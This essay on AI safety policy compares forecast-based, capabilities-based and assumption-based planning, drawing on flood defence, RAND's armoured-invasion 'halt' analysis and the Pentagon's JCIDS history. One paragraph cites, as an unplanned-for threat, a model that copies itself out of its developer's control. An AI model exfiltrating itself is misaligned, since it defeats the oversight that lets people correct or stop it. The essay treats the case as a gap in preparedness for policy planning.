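# Capabilities-based and assumption-based planning for AI safety policy

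## Forecasts, capabilities and assumptions as bases for planning

An AI safety policy is a set of rules or commitments that a company or government uses to try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, and to limit the harm when prevention fails. They have to write it before they know what the next systems will do or who will use them, so they should expect surprises. The practical question is what they should base the policy on.

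Planners in other fields have tried three approaches. The first is to optimise the plan for a point scenario, a single detailed future. The second is capabilities-based planning, which the US Department of Defense adopted in 2001. It means planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities for a wide range of challenges within a budget. The third is assumption-based planning, a five-step method from the US research organisation RAND for finding the assumptions a plan depends on and preparing for them to fail.

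Suppose a river city's engineers forecast that the worst flood of the next fifty years will reach four metres at the central bridge, and the city builds a wall half a metre higher. If the forecast is right, this may well be the cheapest good plan. If the water reaches five metres, or comes up through the storm drains behind the wall after heavy rain, the city has spent its money and has little other protection.

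A capabilities-based planner would start with what the city must be able to do in many different floods: warn people at night, move 20,000 of them to high ground in twelve hours, and keep the hospital running. The planner would test combinations of purchases against slow and fast floods, with and without a power cut, and choose the one that performs best across them for the money. That combination might still include a wall, perhaps a lower one that leaves money for pumps and buses.

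An assumption-based planner starts with the original wall plan and identifies the assumptions behind it, such as that the water will come from the river, the dam upstream will hold, and the pumps behind the wall will have electricity. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the planning period. To address the assumptions that are both, the city might follow the dam's inspection reports, help pay for its repair, and buy generators in case the storm takes down the grid.

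People who write AI policy face the same choice. They can pick a year by which they expect AI systems to automate most AI research, and time their rules to it. They can work out what a government would need to be able to do in a range of AI emergencies. Or they can take an existing policy and ask what happens if, say, pre-release tests miss a dangerous ability.

### Deep uncertainty

How far planners can rely on a forecast depends on the kind of uncertainty they face. *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (Davis, 2012) distinguishes normal uncertainty from deep uncertainty. Under normal uncertainty, analysts understand the phenomenon and know how to value the outcomes, so they can calculate odds as a poker player does. Under deep uncertainty, they lack confidence in at least one of three things: their model of the phenomenon, the probabilities, or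 the value to place on the outcomes.

The definition of deep uncertainty in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* covers disagreement among experts or stakeholders as well as ignorance. For planning, its core is that the people deciding do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the outcomes that matter. A minister whose forecasters contradict each other is therefore deciding under deep uncertainty, even if each forecaster is confident.

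A city with 150 years of river records and a stable climate has mostly normal uncertainty. Its engineers can estimate the flood that has a one per cent chance of occurring in any given year, and build for it. If the climate is shifting or farmers upstream are draining wetlands, the records become a poor guide and the uncertainty deepens. AI policy has no equivalent of the river records. People disagree about how a given capability leads to harm, how likely that harm is, and how much benefit they would give up to avoid it.

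Several writers conclude that policy should not rest on prediction in such conditions. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes two ways "predict-then-act" planning fails. Either the parties cannot agree on a forecast and do nothing, or they agree too readily and their plan fails when events differ from the forecast. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that expert advice given as predictions can undermine public trust. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments cannot let their AI policy depend on one forecast of progress through 2030. However, Mengesha's case draws largely on decision theory and fields such as nuclear safety, not on AI policies that failed because their forecasts were wrong.

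Forecasting is still useful under deep uncertainty. Davis lists at least seven ways to handle uncertainty, and anticipating problems is one of them. For the flood city, the others might mean postponing the decision on the wall's height, installing more gauges upstream, building for a worse flood than it expects, or pouring foundations strong enough to carry a taller wall later. The city could also train its emergency services to improvise and negotiate with the towns upstream about how they manage the river. A forecast helps with nearly all of these, including deciding how long it is safe to wait. It becomes a problem when everything else in the plan depends on it being right.

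### Surprises that someone foresaw

For a planner, a surprise is an event or development that the plan did not provide for. The National Research Council's *Responding to Capability Surprise* (2013), a study for the US Navy, similarly counts an event that could affect a mission's outcome as a surprise if preparations for it are not in place. An event that someone foresaw but others ignored can therefore be a surprise, as can one that nobody imagined.

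Pearl Harbor was partly a case of an ignored warning. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* describes a 1940 meeting of US military officers to identify events that could plausibly lead to conflict. One officer suggested a Japanese air attack on a US Navy base in Hawaii, and the group dismissed the idea out of hand.

The pattern appears to be common. The Defense Science Board's *Capability Surprise* (2009), a study by a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many surprises of the previous century and sorted them into two groups. "Known" surprises, in which the board included cyberattacks, attacks in space and nuclear threats, are those the country should have seen coming but did not adequately prepare for. "Surprising" surprises are those the country might have anticipated, but which were hard to pick out from hundreds or thousands of other possibilities. The board found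 that the main failure in both groups was in deciding which possibilities to act on, and that failures of imagination mattered less.

The study's list of ten reasons for strategic surprise, reprinted in *New Threats Must Drive Big DoD Changes* (Military.com, 2009), fits that finding. Only one entry is about a failure to imagine something, in this case the strategic impact. The other entries are closer to excuses. Officials knew that an event was likely but did not pursue it properly, believed that the adversary would not dare, or imagined the event "but thought it was years away".

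The board's findings warrant some caution because it was working in hindsight. It observed that post-mortems almost always find someone who gave a warning, but when thousands of people are issuing warnings, a search after the event will find a correct one for nearly anything. A reasonable official might not have been able to pick out that warning beforehand. The board's "known" surprises are better evidence of a failure to decide, since by its account the signs were clear and the obstacles were cost, difficulty and institutional habit.

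The distinction changes what planners should buy. An organisation facing threats that people have already described needs somebody with the authority to go through the list, choose, and pay for preparations. Imagining more threats would mostly make the list longer. A list doesn't help with events that nobody has described, so planners should prepare for those by buying things that are useful in many situations. The National Research Council recommended backup systems, training exercises with unexpected elements, and ships with spare power and space so that crews can fit new equipment quickly.

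Mengesha gives AI examples of threats that people have described but nobody has planned for. One is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further, so that it is unclear how dangerous it is. Another is psychological harm that builds up slowly in vulnerable users. According to Mengesha, current company frameworks lack explicit triggers and response protocols for cases like these. If one happened now, it would be a surprise in the planner's sense, even though people had already imagined it.

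### Two meanings of "capability"

In AI policy, "capability" usually means something an AI system can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, covered the twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which specified safeguards should take effect. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must likewise define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to explain how they judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A capability threshold is the "if" in an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y will be in place.

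In capabilities-based planning, by contrast, defence planners use "capabilities" to mean what their own side can do. Davis's *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002) describes them as the "general potential or wherewithal" to deal with a host of possible challenges. "Response capabilities" is a clearer name for them. In the flood example, the height the river can reach is a capability in the AI policy sense, while the number of people the city can evacuate in a night is a response capability.

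Defence planning needs to consider both an adversary's capabilities and one's own. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* describes how, after the 2001 policy change, Pentagon planners studied what adversaries might have or acquire, such as anti-satellite weapons and ballistic missiles, to determine what US forces would need.

AI companies' policies contain some response capabilities. All twelve in METR's survey include measures to prevent misuse of a released model, and nine state conditions for halting plans to release one. But most of these measures act before harm occurs. Mengesha argues that the policies focus on prevention and neglect the ability of companies, governments and infrastructure operators to act together after it fails. So a policy with many capability thresholds may involve very little capabilities-based planning. A company could measure its models' abilities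 carefully and still not have decided whom to contact if the measurements are wrong.

### Where the methods overlap

Capabilities-based planners study threats, but they refuse to depend on one or two point scenarios. Defence writers have often contrasted their approach with threat-based planning, in which planners size and design forces against named adversaries in specified conflicts. Davis called the comparison a red herring, because no one would seriously spend nearly $400 billion a year, about the size of the US defence budget at the time, to insure against the abstract possibility that some threat might arise somewhere.

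*Bad Idea* (2017), a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, likewise calls the dispute largely false and says that the approaches differ in the range of threats they examine. It also illustrates the danger of examining a narrow range. In the late 1990s, the Pentagon commonly planned around a North Korean invasion of South Korea and an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Over the next two decades, the United States invaded Iraq, North Korea did not invade the South, and US forces spent years on large-scale counterinsurgency, which neither scenario included.

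Still, assessing a capability requires scenarios. Whether a city can move 20,000 people in twelve hours depends on whether the bridges are open and the water arrives at three in the morning. Davis accepts this, and adds that people think harder and more inventively about a case that feels real. He also describes how Pentagon planners who used illustrative scenarios came to treat them as the only ones that counted. A capabilities-based plan can turn back into a point-scenario plan in this way without anyone deciding that it should.

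A policy that relies on capability thresholds makes two load-bearing assumptions. According to METR, Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and then working out the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. This method is sensible, but it assumes that the list of paths is close to complete, because a path nobody foresaw has no threshold. The

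 second assumption is that tests do not underestimate the model, yet only seven of the twelve policies state an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during evaluation.

Assumption-based planning also produces scenarios. As Dewar explains, planners take an assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, imagine a future in which it has failed, and ask what they could do now to be better prepared for that future. These scenarios are relevant to the plan because they are derived from it. Planners usually find that they need a response capability, such as the generators behind the flood wall. Listing the assumptions is not enough to show them this. Davis criticises the common practice in which analysts show a policymaker their key assumptions, wait for agreement, and present results that hold only if the assumptions do. He wants the analysis itself to identify reasonable hedges.

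### How to judge a planning method

A planning method performs well if the organisations that use it suffer fewer damaging surprises, adapt faster to those they do suffer, and get more protection for their money. These standards can conflict. A city with large reserves of boats and pumps will adapt quickly but waste a lot of money, while a city that spends its whole budget on the most likely flood will seem efficient but be poorly prepared for a different one. The severity of surprises also matters, because a method that prevents many small ones but misses a catastrophic one has not performed well.

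Measuring any of this is hard, mainly because the city follows only one plan and experiences only one sequence of floods, so there is nothing to compare the result with. If the city stays dry, the reason may be a good plan or mild weather.

Dewar, who helped to develop assumption-based planning, concedes that the surprises it has prevented are hard to count, and offers cases instead. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturing company that its plans appeared to assume the economy would keep booming. The head of planning was taken aback, but agreed to think about a downturn. The market fell before the company had got very far. Dewar says the company was not entirely prepared but not entirely surprised. The method had modest success in warning the company and hardly any in helping it adapt.

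Another of his cases is even harder to evaluate. In 1987 the team found that a proposed US military doctrine rested on the unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The doctrine's drafters revised it to address the importance of keeping that lead, and the lead held. The revision may have helped, or it may equally have made no difference, and there is no way to find out what would have happened under the original text. Both cases also come from one of the method's developers, who chose which cases to report.

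Computer models offer a partial substitute for the missing comparison. Analysts can run two strategies through many possible futures and see how often each does acceptably. Davis gives an example from RAND's work on climate policy. A crash programme to cut emissions did well only in futures where economic growth was high and energy production was slow to decarbonise on its own. A "safety valve" strategy, which began with the same programme but relaxed its timetable if costs ran too high, gave reasonable results in almost all of the futures tested. This comparison exists only inside the model, so it does not test how either strategy would handle developments the modellers left out.

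For real organisations, the best available evidence is a dated record of what the planners wrote before the event, what they had paid for by then, and how long they took to change course afterwards. Recollections are weaker evidence because people who have been through a shock tend to remember being more prepared than they were. Comparing two organisations that faced the same shock with different plans would be better still if they were otherwise similar, but they usually also differ in money, luck and leadership.

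## How capabilities-based planning works: stopping an armoured invasion

A defence ministry that wants to be ready for a wide range of challenges still has to decide what to buy. Davis addressed that problem in his 2002 monograph for the Office of the US Secretary of Defense, written soon after the Pentagon adopted capabilities-based planning. In his main example, an enemy army crosses a border with tanks and other armoured vehicles. The goal is to stop it within 100 kilometres, roughly the depth of Kuwait, using only aircraft and missiles.

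The budget limit in Davis's definition of the method matters because a planner with unlimited money could respond to every uncertainty by buying more of everything.

### Why one demanding scenario is not enough

Davis objects to the point scenario. From the 1960s, American planners sized their forces against a "bounding threat", an enemy so demanding that forces able to defeat it could presumably handle anyone else. Davis calls this a trick that worked reasonably well while the enemy was the Soviet Union, which challenged the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space. In the 1990s the Pentagon replaced the Soviet Union with Iraq and North Korea, and assumed they would have larger armies than seemed likely.

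But a scenario with a bigger enemy army can be easier in other respects. A large force takes time to assemble, so the defenders get more warning. In the scenario, they may also have well-stocked bases close to the front. Forces that pass this test could still fail against a smaller army that attacks by surprise, or that threatens to use chemical weapons on neighbouring countries that let American aircraft use their airfields. Davis argues that no single scenario can avoid this problem.

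According to the National Research Council's *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005), the armed services also often used point scenarios to protect the forces they had and to argue for particular ships and aircraft.

### From scenarios to missions

Davis begins with a list of 15 plausible conflicts, including an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, a Russian threat to the Baltic states, and an American attack on drug lords in Latin America. Each entry is little more than a name, and he considers the list useful mainly for broadening the imagination.

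Next, he looks for "operational challenges", the difficult missions that recur across these conflicts and need the attention of top leaders. He suggests seven, including countering an invading army immediately and finding and destroying mobile missiles that carry mass-casualty weapons. He leaves out missions that the services will prepare for anyway. For example, he says it would be silly for the Secretary of Defense to spend time urging the Air Force to control the skies.

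Davis describes each challenge as something a commander must accomplish, because a count of aircraft or radios doesn't show whether the mission would succeed. He then breaks the mission into the parts it depends on. To stop the invasion, the United States must get forces and supplies into place, establish command and surveillance, suppress or avoid the enemy's air defences, and attack the moving columns. If any of these fails, the mission probably fails too. Davis writes "suppress or avoid" so that the services can choose whether to destroy the defences, fly stealth aircraft past them, or fire missiles from beyond their range.

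Planners can now put together options, meaning different packages of forces, weapons, bases and training, and test how each would do.

### How far the army gets

Davis summarises the test with a chart from RAND's *Measuring Interdiction Capabilities in the Presence of Anti-Access Strategies* (2002). The chart shows how far the army advances under different values of a few variables. A "shooter" is equivalent to one F-16 fighter, though the real force would mix bombers, fighters and missiles.

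| Symbol | Meaning | Values in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| V | Enemy speed, in km per day | 35 or 70 |
| Z | Vehicles the defenders must destroy to stop the army | 1,000 or 3,000 |
| T | Days before air defences are weak enough for attacks to begin | 1 or 5 |
| N | Shooters present on the first day of the war | 100 or 200 |
| R | Additional shooters arriving each day | 12 |
| k | Vehicles each shooter destroys per day | 4 or 8 |

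Z depends on the enemy's morale as well as its size. Davis notes that 1,000 vehicles could be a fifth of a poorly motivated five-division force, or half of a determined two-division one.

A simplified model, much cruder than RAND's, shows how the variables work together. Let t be the number of days of attacks needed to stop the army. Then:

distance = V(T + t), where k[(N + RT)t + Rt²/2] = Z

The army advances at speed V during both the delay and the attacks. When the attacks begin, N + RT shooters are present, and R more join them each day. The expression in square brackets adds up the days worked by all the shooters. Multiplying it by k gives the number of vehicles they destroy.

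In a fairly favourable case, V = 35, Z = 1,000, T = 1, N = 100, R = 12 and k = 4. The attacks start with 112 shooters, so 4(112t + 6t²) = 1,000 and t is about 2.01 days. The army stops after 35 × 3.01, or about 105 km. Davis reports that the same values meet the 100 km goal in the full analysis. The simplified model is close, but too rough to show whether the defenders narrowly succeed or narrowly fail.

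In a bad case, the army moves at 70 km a day, the defenders must destroy 3,000 vehicles, and the army's air defences prevent them from attacking for the first five days. The army covers 350 km in that time. The defenders then need about 4.07 days of attacks to stop it, by which point it has travelled about 635 km. Davis, Bigelow and McEver (1999), in *Analytical Methods for Studies and Experiments on "Transforming the Force"*, put the Saudi city of Dhahran about 540 km along the invasion route, so the army would already have passed it.

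Changing one variable at a time in the favourable case gives these results from the simplified model:

| Change to the favourable case | Distance (km) |
|---|---|
| Twice as many shooters on the first day (N = 200) | 75 |
| Twice as many kills per shooter (k = 8) | 72 |
| Twice the rate of reinforcement (R = 24) | 95 |
| Twice the enemy speed (V = 70) | 211 |
| Three times as many vehicles to destroy (Z = 3,000) | 218 |
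| Five days' delay (T = 5) | 227 |

Doubling reinforcements helps less than doubling the force already there, because the war's first few days decide the result. Davis and Carrillo (1997) had already found this in *Exploratory Analysis of "The Halt Problem"*.

### Testing combinations

The table above is an ordinary sensitivity analysis. It starts from a case the analyst treats as normal and changes one input at a time. Exploratory analysis, the central technique in Davis's method, varies all the inputs together without treating any case as normal.

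The values in Davis's chart make 32 combinations. In the simplified model, only four of them stop the army within 100 km, all with the slower enemy and the one-day delay. The favourable case just misses. With a five-day delay, even the slower army covers 175 km before anyone attacks it, so buying more aircraft can't meet the goal. With the faster army and a one-day delay, the defenders have about ten hours from their first attack to stop it within the 100 km limit. The next dollar should therefore probably go to dealing with air defences sooner or slowing the enemy down, for instance by bombing bridges and other choke points. Davis draws much the same conclusion from the full analysis.

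Davis and colleagues ran a more detailed version with 24 combinations of how many forces were in place, whether aircraft could fly early, and how well command and surveillance worked in the first days. Against a small invading force, the halt distance ranged from 47 to 453 km. With forces in place and aircraft able to fly early, the army advanced 47 km if command and surveillance were excellent and 257 km if they were bad. Only two of the 24 combinations met the 100 km goal.

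Analysts can also give each input a range of likely values and draw from those ranges at random for each run. In one set of 500 runs, the average halt distance was 361 km, but in some runs the attackers advanced much further. A commander who relied on the average and put a small ground force at that distance would face a sizeable risk of losing it.

This exploration requires simple models, because a detailed simulation has too many inputs to explore. Davis therefore wants analysts to check them against detailed simulations, war games and field exercises. An organisation can't run thousands of cases every time it considers a purchase. In a 2012 review for RAND, Davis suggests using the exploration to pick a few test scenarios that each strain a different capability, so that an option that passes them all will probably cope with whatever happens. A study of long-range conventional strikes used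 three kinds of scenario, with targets that required a very fast response, mobile targets that were hard to find, and deeply buried targets. RAND researchers also developed computer searches for the conditions in which a plan fails, as part of a method called robust decision making.

### Who chooses the range?

Exploratory analysis covers only the values and possibilities that someone thought to include. In the 2002 chart, each shooter destroys four or eight vehicles a day. Three years earlier, Davis and colleagues had described how an army might make such estimates too high by moving in short dashes and hiding in between. A unit travelling at 30 km an hour needs only two hours on the road to cover 60 km in a day, so pilots flying on a fixed schedule would mostly arrive when their targets were under cover.

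They found that correcting for such problems could cut a shooter's effectiveness to a half, a third or even a tenth of the nominal figure. The values in the 2002 chart may already include some of these corrections. But if k fell from 4 to 0.4 in the favourable case, the halt distance in the simplified model would rise from 105 km to about 494 km.

The range of cases considered can also decide whether a new idea looks good. *Effects-Based Operations* (2001) works through a proposal by Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, to aim all the attacks at the front of the enemy column. Against an army advancing at 70 km a day in two columns on one route, the attacks slowed the advance by about 65 km a day once they began, and the army stopped after about 160 km. But if the same army used four routes, the defenders had to divide their attacks among eight columns, and most of the advantage disappeared.

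Until then, the calculation assumed that a unit would keep going until it had lost half its vehicles. An army of reluctant conscripts might give up sooner. When the study lowered the threshold to a quarter and added a two-day delay from early strikes on bridges and other choke points, stopping the army early became plausible again, provided enough shooters were present at the start. An analyst could have endorsed or rejected Kent's proposal depending on when they stopped the analysis.

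The analysts in these studies broadly agreed on how an army is stopped and argued mainly about the inputs to their models. AI planners don't agree on how harm would happen, so they would have to test different models of the process as well as different inputs.

### Building blocks

Since planners can't know which war will come, Davis wants them to buy "building blocks" that commanders can combine in different ways. The blocks include military units, equipment, the operations units can carry out, and methods for doing so. The ability to suppress air defences, for example, is useful for stopping an invasion, rescuing hostages or bombing a weapons factory. Planners can develop and test it separately, much as programmers test a piece of software before using it in a larger system.

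The blocks are of limited use if nobody can put them together quickly. Davis gives the example of an army brigade, which looks like a natural block but relies on the larger division for much of its support. Sending one brigade abroad can therefore leave the rest of the division almost unable to operate. An army that wants brigades it can deploy independently has to pay for more support units, and it needs commanders who have practised combining forces from different services. Davis regards the US invasion of Panama in 1989 as a model of such an operation, but notes that it took months to plan.

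An improvement in the blocks may be valuable even if it does little for the standard scenario. Davis considers a small strike force with modern weapons that could deploy quickly. He judges its worth by how many more combinations of warning time and enemy strength it would let the United States handle. In his illustration, intervention without the force almost always fails unless deployment begins well before the war. With the force, intervention can succeed in many cases where deployment starts on the first day of the war, if allies are competent or there is enough territory to fall back through.

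### Choosing within a budget

Planners eventually have to compare very different options, such as a bomb and a headquarters. Davis does this with a portfolio scorecard, which rates each option on several objectives and compares the result with the option's cost. He made up the options, scores and costs to show how the method works.

The scorecard gives two classes of conflict weights of one third and one sixth, and gives force management and deterrence (which includes reassuring allies) a quarter each. The existing force scores 5 out of 10 in all four categories. A package of small smart bombs scores 7, 5, 5 and 7 respectively, for a weighted total of about 6.2.

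Davis then divides that total by the cost. This is a mistake if the aim is to find the best use of additional money, because the total includes the 5 points the country already has. An option that cost $10 million and achieved nothing would get a ratio of 500 and rank first. It makes more sense to divide the gain over the existing force by the cost, as in the last column.

| Option | Score | Cost ($bn) | Score ÷ cost | Gain ÷ cost |
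|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small smart bombs | 6.2 | 0.05 | 123 | 23.3 |
| Standing joint headquarters | 6.8 | 0.25 | 27 | 7.0 |
| Support for independent brigades | 7.1 | 0.30 | 24 | 6.9 |
| Extra F-22 fighter squadron | 6.2 | 0.60 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Command and surveillance package 1 | 6.4 | 1.00 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Command and surveillance package 2 | 7.0 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.0 |

The ranking stays the same, with the bombs still first by a wide margin. But the headquarters and the brigades are now almost tied, whereas the headquarters had a clear lead on Davis's ratio, so the weights matter more. If all four categories counted equally, the brigades would move ahead on gain, 7.5 to 7.0, while the headquarters would still lead on Davis's ratio.

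The right weights can't be calculated, because they reflect how much a government cares about, say, fighting a large war compared with reassuring its allies. Davis suggests scoring the options from about three respectable points of view, such as that of an official worried about readiness today and that of one worried about a powerful future enemy. Options that rank highly from every point of view are good purchases, and opposing them may become embarrassing. Sometimes the rankings differ, as in an example from his 2012 review where the most expensive option looks worthwhile from one point of view and wasteful from another.

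The scorecard also adds up benefits as though each option worked alone, but in the halt analysis the value of one option can depend on another. Better bombs achieve little if the headquarters can't direct them to their targets. Davis acknowledges that such problems are seldom linear at the outset and recommends grouping related purchases into packages before scoring them, which requires another judgment about what belongs in each package.

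The bombs, headquarters and brigades together cost $600 million, and the fighter squadron would cost another $600 million. Whether to buy the squadron depends on what else the country could do with the money, in defence or elsewhere. Davis thinks governments should settle strategy and budget together, going back and forth between what they want to be able to do and what it would cost. He cites the Pentagon's decision to keep enough parachute forces to drop a brigade but not a division, because the larger force was expensive and planners had trouble finding situations that called for it.

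Davis warns against setting the budget by estimating how likely each war is. Some wars are unlikely because the United States is prepared to fight them. If it gave up the ability to stop an invasion of Kuwait because nobody was planning one, somebody might start planning one.

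## How capabilities-based planning performed in the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense adopted capabilities-based planning on 30 September 2001 in its Quadrennial Defense Review, a strategy statement it produced every four years. Over the next decade it reorganised much of its planning around the idea. In 2025 its leaders ordered the closure of the main process that came out of this work, which officials and outside experts had criticised for years as slow and of little use.

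The review argued that the United States could not know who would threaten it decades later, but could anticipate the weapons and methods an enemy might use. It therefore wanted planners to think more about how an adversary might fight than about who it would be or where the war would happen. The same passage called for the capabilities US forces would need against enemies who relied on "surprise, deception, and asymmetric warfare", the last meaning attacks that avoid an opponent's strengths and exploit its weak points. "Capabilities" therefore meant the enemy's in one sentence and America's own in another, and the passage did not specify which the planning was based on.

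### A process for joint requirements

Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, also wanted to fix an older problem, which was that the military services planned separately. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each equip and train their own forces, and "combatant commands" fight with whatever the services provide. *Capabilities-Based Planning* (Walker 2005), a US Army War College study, recounts a visit in July 2002 on which Rumsfeld complained about trying to combine four separate sets of plans at the end of each budget cycle. "It's a train wreck," he said. The services had often tested their proposals in scenarios that ignored what the other services would contribute.

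Moody's *Issues & Recommendations for Instituting Capability-Based Planning in the Canadian Forces* describes one consequence in the field, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Marines had a system that showed the positions of all their ground units. The Army had bought a different one, which did not show the Marines or allied troops.

In March 2003 Rumsfeld asked Pete Aldridge, who had served as under secretary for acquisition, to lead a study of how the department decided what it needed. In its January 2004 report, Aldridge's team concluded that the existing system had suited an era when planners could predict one dominant threat years ahead, but no longer worked when nobody could say who the next adversary would be.

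By then the Pentagon had begun to replace that system with the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). Under the old system, each service worked out its requirements from its own vision of war, and the department tried to fit them together at the end. Under JCIDS, officials would instead start with a joint account of how US forces intended to fight, work out what capabilities that required, look for gaps, and direct the services to fill them. The services could fill a gap with new training or tactics, not just new equipment. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, made up of the services' second-ranking officers, approved the resulting documents.

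JCIDS used only part of the method Davis had described, leaving out the budget limit. The council decided whether a requirement was valid, while separate processes decided whether to fund it, so the council could approve requirements without having to choose among them.

The Pentagon had come closer to joining the two decisions in 1961, when Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, introduced a planning and budgeting system in which officials were supposed to consider needs and costs together. Walker describes how McNamara's analysts used it to compare alternative nuclear forces by the damage each would inflict and the damage the United States would suffer, across several scenarios. McNamara then restructured the forces and cancelled major weapons programmes over the objections of the service chiefs. This is the best evidence that something like capabilities-based planning can change what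 the Pentagon buys. But the analysts had an unusually clear measure of output, and McNamara was willing to impose their conclusions.

### What the services kept

By 2007 the department had rewritten procedures and created new offices for capabilities-based planning, but still had no official definition of it. Officials also used "capability" to mean an objective such as taking a hill, the fire and movement needed to take it, or the infantry company that would do so. In 2004 they agreed on a universal definition, which began with the ability to achieve "a desired effect under specified standards and conditions", but an official could still apply it to all three.

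Some of the difficulties were more fundamental than vocabulary. The more missions one of Davis's building blocks serves, the harder it is to say what it is worth in any one of them. A Predator drone can watch a road or fire a missile at a truck on it, so an analyst comparing the cost of different ways to watch roads must decide how much of the drone's price to count, and there is no correct answer. Similarly, a special forces soldier might gather intelligence, fight and deliver aid on the same day.

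The method also created a lot of work for analysts, who had to consider more scenarios, more variation within each one, and more combinations of forces from different services. The department had put most of its analytical effort into models of two conventional forces wearing each other down. These models were of little help with insurgents or information warfare.

Meanwhile, the services still wrote the budgets and employed most of the department's analysts. Only the Secretary could settle a budget dispute between two services, and a Secretary has limited time and political capital for any one dispute. Joint Staff officers might have helped, but their careers depended on their own services. An AI emergency plan would have the same problem if one office listed the capabilities a government needed and other agencies decided whether to fund them.

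One sign of the services' strong position is that their shares of the defence budget had stayed stable for several decades, although the threats and the amount of money available had changed a great deal. If planners had been moving money to whichever forces best met the country's needs, the shares would probably have shifted more. This evidence is indirect, since a service can change much of what it buys while its share stays the same, and most of those decades came before 2001.

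The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined JCIDS in *Defense Acquisitions* (2008). GAO reviewed the documents behind proposals for new capabilities and found that the services had sponsored almost 70 per cent of the proposals, with little involvement from the combatant commands. It concluded that JCIDS had not been effective in identifying and prioritising needs from a joint perspective.

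The 70 per cent figure is weaker evidence against JCIDS than it seems, because the services employ the engineers and a service can propose something that every commander wants. The commands' minimal participation five years after JCIDS started is more serious, because the process was supposed to begin with the needs of the people who would fight together.

The council does not seem to have corrected for this by rejecting proposals. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, said of the council in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025), "They never met a military service requirement they didn't like". This may be partly because its members come from the services, so an admiral who blocks an Army programme in one meeting can expect the Army's general to look hard at a Navy programme in the next.

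### How the uncertainty got lost

Capabilities-based planning was meant to make the Pentagon examine a wider range of possibilities. According to *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense* (Davis, 2016), a study that Congress requested, the Pentagon's own analytical process hindered this.

In the early 2000s the department began to build a shared set of scenarios and data. Services had been able to defend their programmes by choosing scenarios and assumptions that suited them. The shared set was meant, sensibly, to make them argue about the results instead.

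Policy officials first wrote scenarios that described many difficulties and uncertainties. The Joint Staff then specified how US forces would operate in each scenario. Finally, analysts in the Secretary's office added the details needed for large simulations of a military campaign. This process produced an "analytic baseline", which other analysts were supposed to use as a starting point and then vary.

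The offices seldom varied a scenario much, because a substantial change required a new concept of operations and new data, which they had to develop and agree on. As a result, the Joint Staff's concept of operations usually confined the analysis to a narrow version of the problem, and the policy officials' doubts were left out. The Pentagon was again planning around point scenarios, although it now used several. Davis writes that the process "seriously undercut" what successive secretaries had wanted from capabilities-based planning.

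In 2011 the director of the office responsible for the simulations ended the campaign-modelling work. Critics had called the modelling slow, opaque and weak at handling uncertainty, and had complained that it accepted the services' existing programmes without question. All the services objected to the decision because they used the baselines in their own studies. Some senior civilian officials also disagreed, fearing that the services would become less able and willing to work together. They disliked the substitute, extrapolating from commanders' existing war plans, because those plans were too closely tied to present-day thinking.

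A fixed baseline stops a service from choosing assumptions that favour the aircraft it wants, but it also discourages people from asking what happens if the shared assumptions are wrong. Davis proposed keeping the common factual data, using simpler models, and requiring the services to use varied test scenarios, like those he had suggested in 2012, so that none could choose the easy case.

Davis developed the method, so he has a reason to blame the people who carried it out. But his description of the process matches the complaints of the office that shut it down, which had no stake in his reputation.

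### Roadside bombs in Iraq

Soon after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, insurgents began attacking American vehicles with bombs hidden in or beside the road. This was the kind of asymmetric warfare that Rumsfeld had told planners to expect in his review. Protection against such attacks already existed. Since the 1970s, armies in southern Africa had used vehicles with raised, V-shaped hulls that deflect a blast from below.

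In February 2005 Marine commanders in western Iraq asked for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles. Marine Corps headquarters chose Humvees with extra armour instead, which were available sooner but gave less protection against a bomb under the vehicle. Commanders in Iraq asked again in 2006 through a joint channel for urgent operational needs, and the Pentagon began ordering the mine-resistant vehicles late that year. In May 2007, 27 months after the first request, Robert Gates, who had succeeded Rumsfeld, made them the department's top purchasing priority. They reached Iraq in large numbers about three years after the first request, from late 2007 through 2008.

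The normal planning system had not provided for the vehicles, which arrived because of the urgent-needs channel and the Secretary's personal intervention. GAO told Congress in 2008 that this was part of a wider pattern, in which the demands of the wars had forced the Pentagon to go outside its traditional acquisition process to equip its troops.

This is a harsh test of a method the Pentagon had adopted only 18 months before the invasion. New weapons take many years to develop, so no planning reform could have changed the whole vehicle fleet by 2003. But the mine-resistant vehicles used known technology, and the longest delay came after the request, while officials decided whether to buy them. The case fits the Defense Science Board's finding that organisations fail more often at deciding which possibilities to act on than at imagining them.

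A faithful version of Davis's method may not have done much better. A planner would have quickly found the weakness in an ordinary Humvee, but only after listing "move supplies along roads that insurgents have mined" as a mission. Planners can consider a wide range of challenges and still leave out the one that kills the most soldiers. Davis's own worked example in 2002 was about stopping tanks from the air.

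Better vehicles would not have fixed everything that went wrong, because the war plan also rested on assumptions about what would follow the invasion. Examining such assumptions is the purpose of assumption-based planning.

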